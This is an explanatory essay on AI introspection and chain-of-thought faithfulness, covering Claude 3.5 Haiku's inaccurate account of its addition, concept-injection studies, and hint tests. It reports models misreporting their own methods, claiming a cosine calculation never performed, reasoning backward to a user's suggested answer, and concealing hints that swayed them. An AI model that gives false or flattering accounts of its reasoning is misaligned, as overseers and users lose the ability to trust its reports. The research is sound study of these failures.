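The lookup step is there for a mathematical reason. Before a feature applies its threshold for becoming active, its input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Write $f(x, y)$ for that input when the prompt is $x + y$. It follows that

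$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should receive positive input for both 1+4 and 2+3. If each number contributes separately, the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because the same numbers appear in the same positions. At least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must then also give a positive input, so the feature would respond to a sum that isn't 5. The network therefore cannot get from the separate numbers to a general sum feature in one step, and features for particular pairs provide the intermediate step.

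The interventions mostly matched the predictions from the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the approximate-size features disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

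Better evidence for the lookup feature comes from text without a written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

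Haiku's account of its method is therefore partly right. It did combine the 6 and the 9, though the graph shows the result as "ends in 5" and not as 15. The graph doesn't contain the carried 1 or the sum 3+5+1. The tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum, which doesn't require a carry, and that estimate remained when the researchers disabled the last-digit path. The altered answers are weaker evidence against a carry, because 9+9 and 6+6 would also have required carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same set of features as in the bare sum, so the conversational setting had not made Haiku switch to the school method.

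### A good justification and a false report

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Haiku learning the two skills in different ways. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were right, which didn't require its internal steps to match the explanations.

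This is an origin claim, and the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers did not train a second model on data without the schoolbook explanations to see whether its account changed. Anthropic is suitably cautious in its summary, writing only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. The explanation is still very plausible, since the method Haiku described is the one that would appear most often in its training text.

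"How did you get that?" is also ambiguous. A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants a justification, meaning steps that show the answer is correct. Haiku's reply is a good justification, because anyone can check that 6+9 is 15 and that 3+5+1 is 9 without knowing anything about language models. But the question can also be a request for a report of what happened between reading the sum and answering it. The reply fails as a report, and its correct arithmetic is no evidence that Haiku used the method it described, because both methods give 95.

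An accurate report might have been a worse justification. "It is about 92 and it ends in 5" proves that the answer is 95 only if the estimate is off by no more than 6, since 85 is just 7 away from 92. The reply Haiku gave is more useful to someone checking whether 95 is right, but it would mislead someone trying to predict where Haiku's mental arithmetic will fail.

Anthropic's summary also says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies, but one short exchange cannot establish this. The researchers asked for a brief explanation, which encourages the textbook answer. A model that misdescribes how it adds may still describe other internal states correctly, as later experiments with planted concepts suggest.

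### Stockings and detergent

Psychologists had argued about the same problem in people long before. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a mock consumer survey that asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked directly.

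In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example of various categories that came to mind. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were supposed to be more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

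Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part. These observers' guesses about what would influence an answer closely resembled the participants' reports about what had influenced theirs. In the word experiment, both groups were slightly worse than chance at identifying which cues had worked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what usually causes such choices, and that their reports are right when the theory happens to fit the case. Haiku's reply can be read the same way, since anyone who had learned arithmetic at school and knew only that the answer was 95 could have written it.

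The stockings experiment has drawn the most criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that position probably did not directly cause the choice. Shoppers tend to examine items from left to right. If their rule is to prefer the current pair unless it is worse than the previous one, and the pairs are identical, they will end up with the one on the right. Shoppers who said they chose by quality would then be right about how they chose, even though they were wrong to think that one pair was better. Newell and Shanks compare them to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that skeptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself.

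Nisbett and Wilson conceded that participants might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the cues participants failed to mention might have been less important than the reasons they gave. An early reply by Smith and Miller (abstract on PhilArchive) objected to the statistical tests and argued that the theory was unfalsifiable as stated. The dispute has continued, with Sher and Winkielman (2014) arguing in reply to Newell and Shanks that the pair understated the evidence for unconscious influences.

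More recent evidence suggests that people's reports of how they make choices can be fairly accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between movies, that differed on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they probably drew on more than general theories.

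These results limit what the 1977 experiments can show about people. The objection to the stockings study is that the researchers asked about a remote cause when the participants knew about the process. That objection does not apply to Haiku, because its account was about the process and was still wrong.

### What the graph leaves out

The case against Haiku's account depends on the graph, which is only a partial record of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. They acknowledge that even in these cases, their "narratives" nearly always leave out part of the mechanism. "Two paths to 95" is also a narrative that simplifies a much larger diagram.

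Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it. Such a graph would be nearly useless for the Marrow example. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a similar prompt about an "Aunt Sally", the graph showed only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one, and missed the matching step that induction heads perform. The graph also normally omits inactive features, even though a feature that another feature has switched off can be essential to an answer.

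The imitation may also reach the right output by a different route from the original. In general tests, interventions had fairly similar effects on both models one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. This problem affects the main addition result less than the details, because interventions on Haiku itself support two largely separate paths, one for size and one for the last digit. They do not rule out a carry somewhere in the part of the computation that the graph does not explain, and a different circuit might fit the same evidence.

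*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested directly for an internal "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition by swapping activations between sums that needed a carry and sums that did not. The method seemed to find one in the middle layers, but in those examples the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer. The method failed completely on random pairs of sums, which broke this link.

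Two studies of the information in models' activations give the carry a larger role. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes, small programs that try to recover a particular quantity from activations, on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. At successively deeper layers, the probes could recover information about the structure of the sum, then the carrying and adding, then the final result. This looks more like an ordered procedure than Haiku's parallel paths, but a probe can recover information that the model doesn't use.

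*The Shape of Addition* (2026) probed a model as it generated the digits of a sum, and traced wrong digits to wrong carries. A digit one too low counted as a lost carry, and a digit one too high as an invented carry. This assumes that the model otherwise adds each column correctly, which the researchers checked separately. However, a slightly wrong estimate of size could produce the same errors. The study also considers a continuous "carry potential", which is closer to an estimate than to the 1 written above the next column in longhand addition.

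A model can also write down carries as it works, so that they are in the text before the final answer and available for it to use. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) classified the steps in 202 written solutions to four- and six-digit sums, and counted 405 steps that recorded an output digit and any new carry and 195 that explicitly added a carry from an earlier column. Haiku, by contrast, had answered in one word and described the carry only afterward.

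Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models may have better circuits for representing their own knowledge. To check whether newer models describe their arithmetic more accurately, researchers would need to repeat both parts of the Haiku experiment, asking the model how it got its answer and tracing the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outside researchers build attribution graphs for several open-weight models, so they can do both parts themselves.

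## Planted concepts and whether a model can report its own states

The case against Haiku's account of its addition depended on an incomplete reconstruction of the computation. Concept injection avoids this problem. Researchers plant a known pattern in a model's activations, ask the model whether it detects anything, and compare the answer with what they planted. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports this experiment on nine of Anthropic's Claude models, the best of which detected and named the planted concept about one time in five. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open-weight models, and they disagree about what a correct detection means.

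### Planting a concept

To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread", which removes whatever all such prompts have in common. If $a_c$ stands for the activations for concept $c$ and $\bar{a}$ for the average, the pattern and its later use are

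$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

Here $h$ denotes the model's activations on a new prompt without the injection, $h'$ denotes its activations with the injection, and $\alpha$ sets the injection's strength.

The new prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" on some trials but not others, and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. The word "bread" appears nowhere in the text, so the model cannot have read it there. Control trials use the same prompt with nothing added.

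Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said yes before writing the concept word, and named the right concept. At the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The other seven models did worse, and their scores did not closely follow their general capability. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Some versions of these models that Anthropic trained to avoid refusing requests often claimed injections that had not happened. Base models, which have had only pretraining, also gave many false alarms, and none named planted concepts more often than it gave false alarms.

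Some failures are odd. After an injection of "ocean", a model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

To test whether injections simply made a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Yes answers did not increase. The explanation in the prompt matters a great deal, however. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised its yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but just two answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

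### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey requires introspection to meet criteria of accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. A report can meet some of these and fail others, so a model can make a true statement about itself without introspecting.

Haiku's claim to have carried a 1 fails on accuracy.

A report is grounded if it depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but its report isn't grounded, because it learned the phrase in training and would repeat it whatever was happening in its layers.

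Internality requires this dependence to run through the model's activations rather than through its earlier text. If researchers push a model toward one topic, it may remark after a few sentences that it seems obsessed. The remark is accurate and depends on the intervention, but anyone reading the conversation could have made it.

A metacognitive representation is a model's internal representation of a state as its own. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating its internal pattern for "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the pattern then causes it to add "love". The sentence is accurate and grounded, and the model could not have inferred it from earlier text. Yet the model had not represented itself as thinking about love before it produced the word.

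The experiment therefore asks for a yes or no first. A pattern that pushes the model toward the word "bread" does not obviously push it toward "yes", so a correct yes suggests an intermediate step that detects something unusual. Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. The evidence also covers only part of each answer. When Opus 4.1 wrote that dust felt "artificially prominent in my processing", the experiment confirmed "dust" but could not confirm the description of how it felt.

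### Detecting an injection and naming it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control runs, and Llama gave none in 50. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of usable trials but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama reported an injection in 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%.

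Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and three-quarters of those answers were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words whatever the researchers had planted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. On this view, the right names come from the injection itself, which keeps pushing the model toward the word while it writes. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the later layers. Right names also appeared later in an answer than wrong ones, at some layers about 43 words in compared with 12. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people,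 in which someone detects that something happened but invents the account of what it was.

The controls show that the test can easily mislead. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it still agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so part of the effect remains after accounting for these controls.

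Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the detection step in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Shortly after the injected layer, features they call evidence carriers respond to disturbances in many directions. The evidence carriers suppress later "gate" features, which normally make the model answer no. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detecting from naming.

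The tracing also bears on the worry that some concepts lie along a direction that means "yes". If a single direction governed detection, subtracting concept B from concept A and subtracting A from B could not both trigger detection, because the results point in opposite directions. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both subtractions triggered detection 23% of the time.

Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect planted concepts comes from a particular kind of training. Among saved copies of OLMo 3.1 32B, it first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Before that, the model reported injections more often on control trials than on trials with a real injection. Other training seems to hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection at one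 setting rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and successful naming from 4.6% to 24.1%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a trained tendency to deny inner states as well as a lack of ability.

### Unusual activations and unusual prompts

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model able to detect only that something is unusual would get the same score. They added trials that left the activations alone and changed only the prompt, with lines such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often labeled these trials as injections. They then gave the models a third possible answer, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed near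 chance and tended to answer "injection", Qwen tended to answer "nothing happened", and Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report is grounded and internal. They are right by Lindsey's criteria, since none of the four requires a model to know where an anomaly came from. But a model that says it detects an *injected* thought is also making a claim about the cause, and Singh and colleagues' trials give good reason to discount that claim.

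In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed six models an image, planted a concept, and asked each model what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. With a plain gray image, Gemma 3 27B detected the concept and named it as a thought in 35% of 150 trials, with three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. None of the other five models exceeded 10%.

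They also made the same injection while asking Gemma for the main object and the first word that came to mind. Under the same strict scoring, Gemma gave the planted word in 3% of these trials, compared with 31% when the question was about injected thoughts. This is the best evidence against Lederman and Mahowald's view that the model names the concept correctly only because the injection pushes it toward the word. But the evidence comes from one model, and the two prompts differ in several ways.

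Gemma's success was also fragile, falling from 35% to 3% when the image showed an unrelated object. Stronger injections often led Gemma to report the concept as something visible in the gray image. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it claimed to detect an injected thought for 93% of object pictures, naming "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. A false-alarm rate near zero therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

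### Locating the change

Zou and colleagues asked models to locate a planted concept instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They planted the concept at one of ten labeled words in a prompt, or nowhere, and asked the model for the label or "none". They read the answer from the first output token, so the model could not infer it from text it had already written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six ways of labeling the words, Qwen3 4B was right in 54% of trials with a planted concept, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%.

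On prompts with no injection, the three models correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time. Llama's figure is an average that includes a rate of only 13% when the labels were digits in shuffled order. The tests also used only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the models would probably do worse on an arbitrary concept.

A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. When Zou and colleagues took the two groups' outputs from runs with different injected positions, the model usually reported the position from the later heads' run. Macar and colleagues described a similar division, and Zou and colleagues found it in the models' own components, without training a second network to imitate them.

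In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations at one of nine sentences in the input of OLMo 3 32B. They tested how often the model could identify the disturbed sentence, and compared it with a probe trained on the activations at the point where the model answers. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The probe still reached 37% when the model had random weights, so a disturbance evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network even without training. A model that has learned to detect this trace need not have access to anything else about its computation, such as why it gave an answer.

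Rubin's base model located most of the injections, although Macar and colleagues found that base models could not tell injections from controls. The tasks differ, because Rubin and colleagues told the model that something had changed and asked only where. Rubin's results also conflict with Zou's, which is harder to explain. Zou's models did worse than chance when the planted pattern was a random direction. Half of Rubin's trials used random directions, and the model's overall score of 89.6% means it was right on at least 79% of those. Rubin and colleagues used injections four times the size of typical activations and spread them over a whole sentence, which may explain the difference.

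### Signals that do not reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability of this kind in eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. He altered activations, attention heads or features, asked each model whether its computation had changed, and compared the answers with those from sham runs in which he altered nothing. If $g$ is the strength of a model's report that something changed, the score is

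$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(g_{\text{real}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(g_{\text{real}} = g_{\text{sham}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Over 11,216 pairs of trials the score was 0.5007.

Probes could still recover whether an alteration had taken place, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task got all 200 test trials right. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same answer to the question, but its reported confidence was lower after real alterations, with a score of 0.647.

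Model size cannot explain the conflict with Zou and colleagues' results, since their models had 4 to 12 billion weights. The researchers chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best for each model. Their question also gave the models ten ways to report a change and one way to deny it, which may weaken a trained habit of saying no.

In November, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can report a planted state that strongly affects their behavior. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. With this direction added, Qwen2.5 32B chose deleting a user's photographs over turning on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% for a sadness direction. When Ferrara planted the pain direction during ordinary tasks and then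 asked what had changed, the model never named pain in 2,880 trials, although a probe could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. Keeping the direction active while the models answered did not help much. At about the strength Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials.

The researchers' label for the direction, "pain", may be wrong. Ferrara had models complete "I feel:" with various directions active, and none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. At the usual strength of the pain direction, nine in ten contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". If the state were closer to shame, we shouldn't expect a model to report pain. But a wrong label wouldn't explain why the self-reports failed, because the unmodified Qwen2.5 32B answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports.

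*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) found a similar result when it altered the output of 19 models while they were still writing. Every model assigned lower probability to the text after the change, yet almost none reported tampering. Models that did remark on the oddity blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

Lindsey had a better result in a related test. He inserted "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply to an unrelated prompt, and when he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When he also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activations before the reply, it said the word was intended. The second answer was false, but the difference shows that the model's account of its intention depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

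### Models trained to describe themselves

All these experiments disturb a model artificially. Other researchers train models to predict or describe their own tendencies, then check whether an outsider could do as well. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict form of it for language models, in which the model can recover a quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who has only the model's input and output cannot reliably do so.

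Experiments on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens, show why the comparison with an outsider is needed. Aoki and colleagues describe an early report that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then found that the model generally called the temperature high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. Another model given the same text judged the temperature just as well.

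Ji-An and colleagues made a related claim that models can learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy with classifiers that saw only the input words. Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models can control their activations. Aoki and colleagues tested this by having four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 rounds and giving them a score for their activations after each round. Any control was small and inconsistent, and the activations drifted the same way when the scores were random.

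Binder and colleagues (2024) obtained a more favorable result. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers, and these models did better than other models trained on the same behavior. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but add that a model could succeed by working out the answer it would give and then identifying the property, without representing anything about itself. The advantage also does not appear in every test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran the same comparison on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using predictions about the effects of changed prompts, and neither model predicted itself better than the other model did.

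Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own features and causal structure and found that the models explained their own internals better than other models could. Singh and colleagues think this follows from the architecture, because a model already computes with its own representations, while another model would first have to learn to translate them.

According to Singh and colleagues, the most carefully controlled positive result comes from Plunkett and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose condos, refrigerators and other things on behalf of 100 invented people. For each person, they drew random weights for five attributes and fine-tuned the models on choices that followed these weights, without stating the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how much each attribute mattered. The reports correlated with the weights behind the models'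 choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess the weights; their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Training on examples of accurate self-report raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new kinds of choice, a little below what Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

These reports concern stable preferences, not what happened during a particular answer. A model might be recalling a stored fact about a preference without examining how it decides. An outsider could also estimate the preference weights from enough of the model's choices, as the researchers did.

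*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the training on Qwen3 32B without any examples of self-report. Early in training, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller versions of Qwen3 also learned to choose well, but the reports of the 4B and 8B versions ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

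Atkinson and colleagues then looked for grounding inside the network. For 32 models with accurate reports and 32 with inaccurate ones, they measured which trained components mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The two sets of components overlapped more in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This test could help where nobody can check what a report says. But they built every accurate model on the late copy of Qwen and every inaccurate one on the early copy, so the difference could come from some other effect of longer training.

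### Which self-reports have earned trust

The best-supported report is a yes from a model such as Opus 4.1 under Lindsey's original prompt. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a yes is good evidence that something unusual is present in the activations. A no is worth very little. If half the trials contain an injection and the model reports 20% of them, the probability of an injection after a no is

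$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

The answer lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%. When the model says yes, the concept it names warrants less confidence than the yes itself, particularly if that concept is "apple". The model's explanation of how the thought got there warrants almost no confidence.

A model's reports of its stable preferences deserve moderate trust in narrow settings. When models were trained to have certain preferences, their reports correlated with those preferences at about 0.5 to 0.8, and the correlations were highest in large models or after training in self-report. Reports of emotional states don't yet deserve trust, because the models Ferrara tested almost never reported a planted state that was changing their behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly calls privileged access possible for certain tasks under favorable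 conditions.

These rates do not apply when a user asks a commercial model why it gave a particular answer. Nobody planted the reason, so there is no known reason to check the reply against. And a model that can detect a large pattern inserted into its activations may still have no access to the ordinary steps that produced its answer.

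## What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, so a user who can read it doesn't always have to ask why the model gave its answer. In source criticism, a record made beforehand is closer to Caroline Henderson's letters of 1936 than to a memoir from 1970. The chain of thought may also have helped produce the answer, because a model computes each new token from everything it has written so far. These are good reasons to prefer it to an explanation given afterward, and some researchers go further. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treat chains of thought as a technique for interpreting models.

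A model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting errors into them. Answers that depended on the reasoning should have changed, but they often stayed the same. The effect of written reasoning also seems to depend on the model. Chen, Plaat and van Stein had two sizes of Pythia solve math problems with and without written reasoning, then moved a small set of features from the runs with reasoning into the runs without it. This made the answer more probable in the model with 2.8 billion weights but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. Even in the larger model, the result shows only that the reasoning contributed to the answer. The text could still leave out other causes.

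### Planting a hint

To measure what a chain of thought leaves out, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, and the easiest way is to add that influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "I keep coming back to C." If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

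Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, before companies sold models trained to reason at length. In one test, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the new question, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

*CRoS* (2026) gives a clear definition of the usual score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning admits the hint's influence}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

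The hints point to wrong answers on questions that the model gets right without help, so if it switches to the hinted answer, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. The questions are also open-ended, which makes the hinted answer hard to reach by luck.

Chance is a bigger problem with multiple choice, where two runs can easily differ for no interesting reason. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) deals with this by sampling 200 or 500 answers to each question under each condition. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, subtract a baseline instead:

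$$\Delta = \text{rate of choosing the hinted option without mentioning the hint} - \text{rate of choosing it with no hint present}$$

Suppose a model chooses a certain wrong option in 5% of runs without a hint and 45% of runs with one. In 20% of all hinted runs, it chooses that option without mentioning the hint. Then $\Delta$ = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. This can slightly understate how often the hint changes the model's choice without being mentioned, because it assumes that all the choices the model would have made anyway are among those 20%.

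Researchers also have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint, and they usually leave that judgment to another language model. The judge in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) is lenient and accepts any sign that the model was aware of the hint, even a remark that an option "seems to be what is expected". *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates reasoning that only mentions a hint from reasoning that uses it as a reason in at least one step. Suppose a model notes that the user suggested C, then argues for C entirely on the merits. The lenient judge would count this as a mention, even though the model never states that the suggestion influenced its answer. Two studies may therefore report different percentages because their judges were given different instructions.

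Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Newer models still leave hints out of their written reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models from six families, each on 60 difficult science questions that that model could usually answer. The hint was a wrong answer in a metadata tag near the question. Every model chose the hinted answer more often with the hint than without it, and $\Delta$ ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5.

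A low $\Delta$ can mean that a model mentions the hints it follows or that it ignores hints. Dhoot and colleagues separated the two and found no significant correlation between how often a model followed hints and how often it concealed the ones it followed. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but concealed them at about the average rate, while GPT-5.5 concealed them most often but followed them only moderately often. Concealment matters more to someone relying on a chain of thought to explain an answer, because it determines how strongly a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint suggests that the model didn't follow it.

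### A root, a cosine and a suggested answer

Hint tests compare a model's written reasoning with a cause in the prompt. Researchers can also use attribution graphs to compare it with the computation inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues did this for written solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that misdescribed its addition.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. As Haiku wrote out its solution, features for the square root of 64 were active, so the written step corresponded to a step the model had taken. Another problem required the cosine of a large number, which Haiku can't easily calculate. Haiku wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. Anthropic compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is speaking without caring whether what one says is true. The evidence supports a narrower claim,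 that Haiku reported a calculation that doesn't appear in the graph. Because these graphs miss a good deal of the model's computation, a missing calculation is weaker evidence than a visible one would be.

When a user suggested an answer to a hard cosine problem, Haiku sometimes worked backward from it. Suppose the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user thinks the result is 4. Dividing 4 by 5 gives 0.8, so a model can write that the cosine is 0.8, then multiply by 5 to get 4. The multiplication is correct, so a reader who checks only that each line follows from the one before will find no error.

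Lindsey and colleagues checked this by changing the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. On the square root problem, which also came with a suggestion, Haiku always worked out that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer, though with some second-guessing. The cosine of a number doesn't depend on what the user believes, so changing the suggestion is enough to discredit the cosine Haiku wrote, and anyone with access to the model could do this. The graph also shows how the suggestion reached the intermediate step.

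Neither test explains why Haiku used the suggestion. Anthropic calls the behavior "motivated reasoning", but a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show why the model attended to the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for using hints may be involved. They also point out that they chose somewhat artificial prompts and had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor reading an unfamiliar chain of thought would not have such a guess.

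### Omission and falsehood

Haiku's claim to have calculated a cosine was false, but a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may contain no false statement. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used hints that gave the correct answer to questions a model had got wrong, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint. Every line of such a chain could be true, and an expert checking it would have no reason to suspect anything. When the hint is wrong, the argument for its answer must contain a mistake or a gap. An expert might find it, but it would look like an ordinary error rather than the effect of a hint.

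Omissions are therefore harder to catch than false claims. A statement that a calculation took place gives the reader something specific to test. An omission comes to light only if somebody runs the prompt again without the missing cause, which usually means suspecting that cause beforehand. (Training models to predict what a hint would do to their answers is one possible way around this.)

Training can affect whether a model's written reasoning discloses or hides that it followed a hint. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to four saved copies of OLMo 3 32B, using 100 questions and 20 samples per question. The copy saved just after the model learned to reason from examples followed hints most often but was also the most open about them. Its transcripts often worked out the right answer, noted that the hinted answer was different, and described giving in to the hint. After direct preference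 optimization, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to argue for the hinted answer and present it as its own conclusion. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced hint-following further without making the model more open.

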